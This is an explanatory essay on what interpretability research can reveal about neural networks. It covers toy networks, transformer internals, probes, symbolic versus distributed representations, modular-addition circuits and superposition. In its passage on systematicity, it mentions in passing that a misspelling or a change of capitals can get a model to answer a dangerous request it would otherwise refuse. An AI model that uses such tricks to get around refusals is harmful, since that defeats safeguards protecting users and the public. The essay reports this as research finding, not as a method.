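# What looking inside a neural network can and cannot tell us about how it thinks

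## What would it mean to explain a network's thinking by looking inside it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Developers choose a layout and an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, have billions or trillions of these internal numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the people who train them to gardeners, who can grow a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

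Interpretability research tries to explain a network's thinking by examining what happens inside it. "Thinking" here means the computation between input and output, and doesn't imply consciousness. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a popular comparison with reverse engineering, in which an engineer takes a compiled program, a long list of machine instructions, and works back to something like the original source code. The comparison is a little generous, because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, did not begin as readable code.

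### A network with eleven weights

The rule "if x then y else z", where x, y and z are each 0 or 1, takes a programmer one line to write, and anyone who reads the line knows what it will do. The line is in *symbolic form*, which means it consists of discrete, named items and explicit rules for combining them.

artint.info's *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of an online textbook, trains a tiny network on the same rule. Two hidden units each multiply the three inputs by fixed numbers, add a constant, and replace any negative result with zero (the "relu" below). An output unit combines the two results and squashes the sum *s* into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. After 10,000 passes through the eight possible examples, one training run ended with this network:

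$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(2.47x + 0.0000236y - 2.74z + 2.74)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z - 3.84)$$
$$\text{output} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-4.42h_1 + 6.64h_2 + 4.95)$$

The eleven numbers in these equations are the *weights* (counting the constants). Training fixes them, and they stay the same whatever the input. The values of h₁ and h₂ are *activations*: the network computes them afresh for each input. Three forward passes, worked out from the equations, look like this:

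| x, y, z | h₁ | h₂ | Sum before squashing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 5.21 | 3.79 | 7.09 | 0.999 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 5.21 | 0 | −18.08 | about 0.00000001 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.95 | 0.993 |

All three answers are right, but it is hard to see why from the weights. The same chapter also gives a version with weights set by hand, where h₁ = relu(x + y − 1), h₂ = relu(−x + z) and output = sigmoid(−5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂). The rule is almost readable in this version. h₁ is 1 exactly when x and y are both true, h₂ is 1 exactly when x is false and z is true, and either one pushes the output up to 1. According to artint.info, weights this easy to explain do not arise in practice, and different training runs can give quite different weights.

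With some patience, we can understand the learned version too. The constant 4.95 puts the output near 1 by default. The unit h₁ is positive unless x is 0 and z is 1, and it lowers the output. The unit h₂ is large only when x and y are both 1, and it raises the output again. So the network gets the same eight answers by a different method, in which the output is true by default, h₁ makes exceptions, and h₂ overrides some of those exceptions.

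Even so, nothing in the learned network corresponds to x alone. The input x feeds strongly into both hidden units, and h₁ mixes x with z. This is a small example of a *distributed representation*, in which many units help represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Large networks seem to do this to a much greater degree and to store more features (properties they represent and use) than they have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition and try to undo it with tools called sparse autoencoders.

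The difficulty is working out what the numbers mean. All eleven weights are on the page, and researchers with a large model can likewise read every weight and record every activation on any prompt. Quanta Magazine remarks that any neuroscientist would envy such data. Outsiders who study a commercial model may lack this access, but its owners have it and face the same difficulty. Patient inspection was enough to find the meaning of eleven weights, but nobody is going to find the meaning of billions that way.

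### The transformer in outline

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes this design using the dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards.

The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token in a learned table of about 38.6 million weights, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through twelve *layers*. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position, one from an attention part and one from a small feedforward network much like the example above, with 3,072 hidden units. The final vector at each position is therefore the starting vector plus 24 additions. Researchers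 call this running total the *residual stream*. Before each part receives the vector, a normalization step removes its overall length, leaving mostly its direction. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token, appends it to the text, and starts again.

The feedforward parts work on each position separately, so only attention moves information from one token to another. At every position, each attention head (GPT-2 small has twelve per layer) computes a *key*, which indexes what the position holds, a *value*, which holds the information itself, and a *query*. The head matches the query against the keys of the earlier positions and adds in their values in proportion to the match. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate attention with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". In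 simplified form, one head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the feedforward parts combine the two names and retrieve "plays basketball" from the weights. A second head moves that information to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball".

Attention at each token uses nothing that comes later, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the text grows. The program stores them in the *KV cache*, and Pakniyat proves that using the cache is exactly equivalent to recomputing everything. In GPT-2 small, each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache (a key and a value, each of 768 numbers, in each of twelve layers). By Beckmann and Butlin's count, the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

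### Policy, memory and "the system"

Most of what people want explained is behaviour over time, and the weights and the latest input are not enough to explain it. artint.info's *2.1 Agents and Environments* describes an agent, meaning anything that acts in an environment, as having access only to what it perceives now and what it has retained from before. Its example is a program that orders toilet paper for a household, buying heavily when stocks are fairly low and the price is under 90% of the average of the past 20 days. Two copies of the program can see the same price and stock today but place different orders because they remember different averages.

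The *policy* is the rule that turns the current input and memory into the next output or action. A neural network's weights determine its policy. The *memory state* is everything carried over from earlier steps that affects the next one. For a language model, that includes the text in its context and any notes it has stored elsewhere. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) also treats the KV cache as a memory state, one that grows with each token. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) class the transformer as a recurrent network (an older design that carries a state from step to step) whose state can grow without limit. They also found that a model could sometimes do nearly as well with an eighth of its cache, so much of what a model stores may not matter much to what it does next.

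*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) claims that the cache carries no information beyond the residual stream. The residual stream in turn follows from the tokens and the weights, so somebody who had both could rebuild the whole cache. Beckmann and Butlin nevertheless hold that the cache gives a conversation a much richer continuity than a transcript could. These claims seem compatible, because the cache contains results already computed, such as the fact that this Jordan plays basketball, in a form that the next step can use directly.

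Beckmann and Butlin distinguish three things that "the system" could mean: the model, which is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define; the hardware running it; and a *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs on one conversation. They ask which of these, if any, might count as a mind. The hardware is a poor candidate, because successive steps of a single chat may run in New York, Texas and California, while one chip serves many chats at once. The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that our conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory.

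The choice matters for explanation, whatever one's view on minds. "It knows the user's name" is usually false of the weights but true of a run together with its context. Pakniyat complains that the control-theory literature often makes a related mistake, confusing the steps from layer to layer within one prediction with the steps from token to token. Models that call outside tools add a third sequence of steps, with irregular timing. An account of one pass through the layers may be correct and still leave out why the model did something forty steps later.

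### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two basic ways to find out what a network's activations mean. One is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information. The other is an *intervention*, which changes an activation during a run to see what effect this has. In activation patching, for example, the researcher replaces the activation with its value from another run. If the output changes, the network was using the information in that activation.

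The eleven-weight network shows that a unit can carry information that the network barely uses. Taking the printed weights as exact, when x is 1 and z is 0, h₁ is 5.2100236 if y is 1 and 5.21 if y is 0. A probe with a threshold between those values would recover y every time, but the difference changes the final output by less than a millionth. The network does use h₂ on the input 1, 1, 0. If, before the last step, we replace h₂'s value of 3.79 with the 0 it had on 1, 0, 0, the output falls from 0.999 to nearly 0, although the input is unchanged.

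*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's laboratories, lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet could still alter its knowledge of the concept by editing another. In other cases, when one part was switched off, other parts took over its function. A positive result from an intervention is therefore good evidence that a part matters on the inputs tested, but a null result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other parts may have compensated.

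### Three different aims

People who want to understand a network may want to know what an internal state represents, which algorithm the network is running, or how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers disagree about which of these counts as understanding. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as the translation of a network's computations into algorithms that humans can understand. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Success at one of these aims does not guarantee success at another, so they should not be treated as stages of a single project.

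Knowing what a state represents does not tell us how the network uses it. Someone could establish that h₂ is large only when x and y are both 1 without knowing whether the network uses this to raise or lower its output. A different weight, 6.64, determines that. Claims about algorithms need evidence about how the states interact. Causal abstraction, a formal standard for such claims, requires matching interventions on the network and on the proposed algorithm to have matching effects.

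Knowing the algorithm also doesn't tell us what a network will do on new inputs. The learned network and the hand-set one both compute "if x then y else z" on all eight inputs from the training data. When x is 2 and y and z are 0, an input neither was built for, the hand-set network outputs 0.993 and the learned one outputs 0.002. If any non-zero x counts as true, the rule's answer is y, which is 0, so the hand-set network is wrong even though it is the readable one. Both descriptions of the mechanism were accurate for the inputs they covered. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks change during training, warns that an explanation checked only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It says a real mechanism should also predict what happens when the data shift.

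*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the converse failure, predicting behavior well without understanding the mechanism. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. The other also requires the parentheses to nest properly, so it rejects ")(". Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings where the rules disagree, most networks fell into a counting group or a nesting group, and a few used only the first symbol.

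Examining a network's attention heads on familiar strings gave a useful prediction of how it would handle new ones. Networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings if they had a head that picked out positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones up to that point. The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. In networks with one type of these heads, performance on the nesting rule got worse, as expected. In networks with another type it improved, which showed that those heads had been hindering the rule even though their presence reliably predicted that a network would follow it.

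The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues accept this because they aim to infer which rule a network follows from the traces the rule leaves, and those traces need not cause the network's behavior. But their forecasts rest on a correlation across hundreds of sibling networks trained on a toy task with two known candidate rules, and they concede that researchers studying real models may have neither the sibling networks nor the known rules. For models in general, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

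## Why might a network's thinking have no readable symbolic form?

The researchers who studied the parenthesis networks knew in advance which two rules to look for. Nobody has a list of rules to look for in a large language model, and many people suspect that none exists. In their view, the model's thinking emerges from a huge number of small numerical operations, and nobody could write it out as rules, however long they studied the weights.

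People who say that a network's thinking has no readable symbolic form can mean different things. Some mean that the network stores no symbols, so nothing inside it functions as a word or a line of code. Others mean that an exact symbolic account exists but is far too long to use, or that any account short enough to use will be wrong on some inputs. These claims are largely independent. A network that stores no symbols might still have a short symbolic description, just as a short equation describes a planet's orbit very well even though the planet contains no equations.

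Any network on a digital computer has a symbolic description, because it consists of a program and a finite list of numbers, both of which are strings of symbols. A table could in principle replace the program. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the table could list every possible input next to the model's response, in about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ rows. The dispute is over whether a network has a symbolic description that a person could read and use.

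The philosopher Mark Bedau's notion of *weak emergence* makes the pessimistic view more exact. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and the rules governing them, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. The rules are simple, but usually the only way to find out what a starting pattern will do is to run it. On this view, a network's weights determine everything it does, but we have no quicker way to predict its behaviour than running it.

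Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a similar observation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that the low-level mathematical facts fix everything about a network, but that analysing those facts alone does not reveal its higher-level properties. That leaves open whether there is a shortcut for predicting the network's behaviour without running it. Some patterns have such a shortcut even in the Game of Life. A "glider" on an otherwise empty grid moves one square diagonally every four steps, forever, so we can predict its position without running the simulation. Anyone who claims that a particular behaviour is weakly emergent therefore has to show that it has no such shortcut.

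### The connectionist argument

The idea predates language models. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed that the human mind works like a network of simple numerical units, and they had to explain what this meant for the older view that the mind manipulates symbols. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes models in which the numbers stand for features much finer than the concepts people consciously use when they think about a task. In an example Smolensky gave during the debate, a network's representation of a cup of coffee might include activity for hot liquid, for brown liquid touching porcelain and for a burnt smell. Subtracting the representation of an empty cup leaves a representation of coffee as it is in a cup, which is rather different from that of coffee in a jar. Nothing in the network stands for coffee in every context, as the word "coffee" does.

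Smolensky thought rules still had some use as approximations. In his account, the units settle on whatever result best satisfies many numerical constraints at once. From a distance this can look as if the system had followed strict rules, though its behaviour will sometimes depart from them. Even John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, took this view seriously. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a note on Smolensky's paper, he wrote that it was well worth exploring the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient, especially where intuition plays a large part.

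In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) reached a more radical conclusion, that beliefs as we ordinarily conceive them do not exist if human minds work like the small network they trained. When we explain what somebody did, we usually pick out one belief among many. A woman who takes an umbrella to work may believe both that it will rain and that the umbrella belongs to a colleague who wants it back, and we assume there is a fact about which belief made her take it. Ramsey and colleagues trained their network to judge sixteen simple propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. All sixteen answers came from the same weights, each of which helped with many answers. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored "belief" caused a particular output, because no separate part of the network encodes any one of them.

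The lack of a readable symbolic form doesn't show that a network has no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics doesn't support our everyday notion of middle-sized objects, yet nobody infers that there are no tables or chairs. A belief could be a real pattern in what a network does without being stored in a separate place in its weights.

Later experiments on language models give a more mixed picture. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses work in which researchers altered one middle layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if the researchers had changed a single belief. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". So the fact behaved like a separate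 item in some respects and like a one-way association between words in others. As the cases from Quanta Magazine showed, a successful edit also doesn't establish where the model stored the fact.

### The reply from systematicity

The best-known defence of symbols is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988). Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property, called *systematicity*, by construction, because the two sentences use the same symbols in different slots. A traditional neural network could learn either sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if networks lack systematicity, they are poor models of the mind, and if they have it because they implement a symbol system, then the symbolic theory is right and the network is only a detail of how the symbols are implemented.

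Symbols inside modern language models would be good news for interpretability, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that we shouldn't expect to find them just because the models are quite systematic. The paper reports that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and that the model still mostly obeyed the rules of syntax. Larger models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as a proof about prime numbers in the style of Shakespeare. They aren't perfectly systematic, since a misspelling or a change of capitals can make a model answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. But people are imperfectly systematic too, and let what they know about the world distort their judgments of logical validity.

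Griffiths and colleagues conclude from this that systematic behaviour is weak evidence for symbols in either kind of mind. They suggest that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem a mind has to solve, while numerical processes describe how the mind solves it. Language models learn from text and code that symbolic systems produced, so symbolic regularities in their behaviour are unsurprising. Internally, networks might implement ordinary symbol systems or nothing of the kind, and Griffiths and colleagues expect something in between. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, so they call for more study of the internals.

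A network's thinking could have the structure of sentences without using discrete symbols. The *language of thought* hypothesis holds that some thinking uses inner representations with this structure. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the Classical version, the representations are digital, like the strings in a computer. In the Nonclassical version, they have parts that work like subjects and predicates, but the system encodes and processes them non-digitally. Piccinini argues from neuroscience that the Classical version is false of brains. That conclusion doesn't carry over to artificial networks, but the same distinction applies to them.

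There is some evidence that language models can store structured facts without containing anything that looks like a sentence. Chalmers describes a study in which researchers gave a model sentences about where people live, then trained one probe to detect names and another to detect countries. They matched each name to its country using the finding that when the model links two items, their vectors share values in a particular subspace. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". However, the researchers fixed the categories in advance, so the method could not have discovered a kind of proposition that nobody had thought to look for.

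### Would a complete set of rules be an expert system?

A recent argument is meant to prove that we can't give a readable account of anything that makes language models valuable. It relies on the history of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s. To build them, engineers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. These programs succeeded in some narrow domains but failed as a route to general AI.

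Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no one could fully explain a language model. A full explanation would yield a set of human-readable rules describing what the model does on every input, and such a set would be functionally equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture.

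Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates the rules with an expert system, the term covers any readable set of rules. When Cheng appeals to history, it covers only the sets that people actually wrote, mostly from interviews. The weakness of those systems shows that specialists cannot state enough of what they know. It is little evidence against rules extracted from a trained network, which would not depend on what any specialist could put into words. By assumption, those rules reproduce the model on every input, so they would be exactly as capable as the model and there would be no contradiction.

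Cheng also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. It uses an ancient Chinese parable from the *Zhuangzi*, in which Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force he has just applied, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng says that rules cannot capture such knowledge, however many are added, because its variables are continuously coupled. This has some force against crude if-then rules, but physicists routinely describe continuously coupled systems with differential equations. Cheng counts formulas among our "discrete" tools as well, and compares them to mosaic tiles that can only approximate an oil painting. But this is only the weaker claim that short accounts are approximate, and it gives no reason to think that whatever the approximation leaves out is the valuable part.

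The comparison with Cook Ding doesn't fit a language model especially well either. Cheng describes billions of parameters that all influence one another at once. But in a running transformer, the weights don't change, and the activations go through the layers in a fixed order. We know which numbers feed into which, even if we don't know what they mean.

Cheng also cites a more solid result, the "Complexity Gap Theorem", which holds that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. Any description shorter than the shortest exact description of a network's behaviour must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it would itself be the shortest. But the theorem, as Cheng states it, does not specify how often the simpler explanation fails or whether the failures matter. Nor does it imply that a network with many weights needs a long description, since a large network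 may be computing something simple.

### An exact translation that does not help

For some networks, including the eleven-weight network from the textbook, we can construct the complete set of if-then rules that Cheng's argument excludes. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains that a network of relu units divides the space of inputs into flat-sided regions and computes a linear formula within each one. Once we know which units have a positive sum and which output zero, only multiplication and addition remain. We can therefore rewrite the network as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a formula.

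The eleven-weight network needs two questions: whether 2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74 is positive, and whether 3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84 is positive. The answers lead to one of four formulas for the sum before squashing:

| h₁'s sum positive? | h₂'s sum positive? | Sum before squashing |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 13.12x + 26.63y + 13.62z − 32.66 |
| yes | no | −10.92x − 0.0001y + 12.11z − 7.16 |
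| no | yes | 24.04x + 26.63y + 1.51z − 20.55 |
| no | no | 4.95 |

Apart from rounding, this tree agrees with the network on every input, including those where the network breaks the intended rule. It consists entirely of explicit conditions and formulas, but no one would recognize "if x then y else z" in it. The informal description, a default with exceptions, is less exact but explains much more.

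Larger networks make the problem far worse. Freeborn trains one with three inputs and two layers of 24 relu units, about 700 weights in all. Twenty-four planes can cut three-dimensional space into at most 2,325 regions, and the second layer can cut each of these into as many again, so the equivalent tree could need up to 5.4 million formulas. The real number is probably much lower, but the ceiling rises quickly with the number of inputs. If the input were an image of 784 pixels, the 24 units of the first layer alone could have almost 17 million on-off patterns. (Whole transformers need a different translation, because attention and normalization multiply and divide activations.)

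So large networks quite plausibly have exact accounts that are too long to use, at least when those accounts are decision trees. The same function might still have a much shorter description in other terms, which the decision tree would not reveal.

### A network with a short formula

One well-known small network does have a readable symbolic description. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 wraps around to 17. The network had more than 200,000 weights and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorized those pairs and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

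A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too large. The network does something else. It turns each number into a position on a circle, adds the two numbers by adding their angles, and then compares the total with every possible answer. More precisely, the weights that read in the number *a* store the sine and cosine of 2πk*a*/113 for a few whole numbers *k*, which set how many times the circle goes round as *a* runs from 0 to 113. The attention and feedforward parts then combine the values for *a* and *b* using identities familiar from school trigonometry. Writing *w* for 2πk/113, the one for cosine is:

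$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights use a similar identity to compare this total with each candidate answer *c*. The network's score for *c* is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The candidate with the highest score is the answer.

For each value of *k*, the right answer gives the largest cosine. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, which here requires k(a + b − c) to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and *k* is smaller than 113, a + b − c must itself be a multiple of 113, which means *c* is the right answer.

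One cosine would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. Several cosines together give a much clearer result, because they all peak at the right answer and disagree about the others. For 50 + 80, if all five terms have equal weight, the scores include:

| Candidate answer | Score from k = 14 alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
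| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies from its computation, but improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also fitted the formula to the network's scores, about 1.4 million numbers, and five coefficients accounted for 95% of the variance.

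The formula is therefore only an approximation of the network. But replacing the real scores with the approximate ones reduced the error on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. For this task, the part of the network that the formula misses seems to be mostly noise, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Cheng's thesis. The missing 5% might matter for other purposes, for instance to somebody who needed a guarantee about every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision.

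This case shows that a distributed network with no stored rule for addition can still have a short and useful symbolic description. It gives much less reason to expect one for a language model, because modular addition has a simple mathematical structure and the network had little capacity for anything else. Even so, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still investigating three years later how such features emerge from random starting weights.

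Another network trained on the same sums may use a different formula. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results when they changed the number of layers, the prime or the share of pairs used in training. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism.

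Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" suggests why richer tasks may produce different results. He argues that deep learning systems often do pick up real regularities, but that their competence tends to consist of many locally reliable fragments and rarely of a few general principles. Their internal variables also often fail to match the natural variables of the subject. If he is right, a faithful account of a large network would probably have to be a long list of special cases.

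### Looking for beliefs and goals

A trigonometric formula explains how a network adds, but to know whether an AI system is dangerous, we would want to know what it believes and what it is trying to do. Chalmers therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which aims to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game.

He argues that a list of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves out the system's attitude toward it, and a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. The ideal would be a *thought log*, a running record of the system's main attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then a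 judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers thinks a system can have beliefs without an architecture built around them, and he does not claim that networks contain sentences. He defines attitudes so broadly that even a thermostat has something like a goal. This lets researchers avoid arguments over whether AI systems have minds, but it also makes attitudes rather easy to attribute. The log of attitudes would therefore be informative only if its entries predicted behaviour better than the thermostat's "goal" does.

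The programme needs a theory of which computational states amount to which attitudes, but doesn't yet have one. Philosophers call this *psychosemantics*. Existing theories mostly rely on two ideas. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which is roughly what probes measure. The other is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it, which interventions can test. According to Chalmers, the first idea works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy. The second handles those concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open. He concedes that there is no complete theory and that it isn't obvious whether one is possible. He expects the work to take decades.

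Chalmers would like an ideal log to include a system's reasons, with links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to produce. That requires a fact about which belief led to which decision, and Ramsey and colleagues, in their older argument about connectionism, denied that there was such a fact for their network. It might still be possible to log a system's beliefs when its reasons can't be logged.

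### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a broader conjecture, which covers algorithms and concepts of any kind. They hold that a network that generalizes must have learned some structure in its training data, and that its internal workings therefore already contain an explanation of its behaviour that researchers could extract. But humans might not be able to understand that structure. They call a concept *alien* if it matters to the machine's computation but nobody could translate it into terms that humans understand. The circular arithmetic of the modular addition network was unexpected but not alien, because anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it.

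The strong form of their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given plenty of time, memory aids and good explanations. The weak form is the same claim about most important behaviour. They say that they offer no arguments for the principle, and that without at least the weak form the field would face insurmountable obstacles. Several of its terms still need definitions, including "most" and the class of systems it covers, so at present it would be hard to say what evidence could refute it.

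Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But simulating something is not the same as understanding it. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out every multiplication in GPT-2 small and arrive at its next word without learning anything about why the network produced that word. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own account of understanding, explanations compress what they explain, but compression alone is not enough, since a zip file compresses its contents without making them any easier to understand. So even if a network has found a compact way to do something, we may not be able to follow it.

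## How much meaning do single neurons and directions carry?

Before researchers can look for algorithms or beliefs in a network, they have to decide which of its numbers to read. The obvious choice is the *neuron*, another name for a hidden unit such as h₁ in the eleven-weight network. Ideally, each neuron would stand for one thing, and researchers could label neurons one by one.

Researchers can sometimes work out what a single neuron detects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes thousands of hours spent studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, and others to dog heads facing either way. The evidence for the curve detectors was unusually thorough. The researchers tested the neurons on synthetic curves and rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour started. They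 also worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set weights by hand that behaved much like the learned ones.

A neuron labelled 4e:55 was harder to explain because it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Language models have such neurons too, including one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections between them that nobody can consider individually.

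Neuron 4e:55 may detect something that cat faces and car fronts have in common, or the network may have put unrelated things in one neuron to save space. Olah and colleagues rejected the first explanation. They wrote that the neuron detected a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Nick Cammarata, a co-author, changed his mind about this in 2026, but by then the field had built many of its tools on the second explanation.

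Another part of InceptionV1 provided better evidence that the network was saving space. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, it probably didn't combine them out of an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks.

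### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition allows a network to store more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that its activations are a point on a plane, and it needs to store three features. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer stores a feature by adding its direction to the activations. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activations and that direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

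| Active features | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, B and C each read −0.5. A ReLU sets both to zero, so the output is exactly right. When A and B are both active, each reads 0.5, half of what it should. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are active.

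The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each is active half the time. Researchers call rarely active features *sparse*. Much of what a language model needs to represent is probably sparse, since most sentences don't involve Korean or any particular bridge.

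*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. In one experiment, a network had to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them, using the formula

$$x' = \mathrm{relu}(W^{\mathsf{T}}Wx + b)$$

Here *x* lists the strengths of the features, and the columns of *W* are their directions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

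Large networks have much more room for features. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But small overlaps add up, so with 100 other features active at full strength, the reading of a feature would typically be off by about 0.36.

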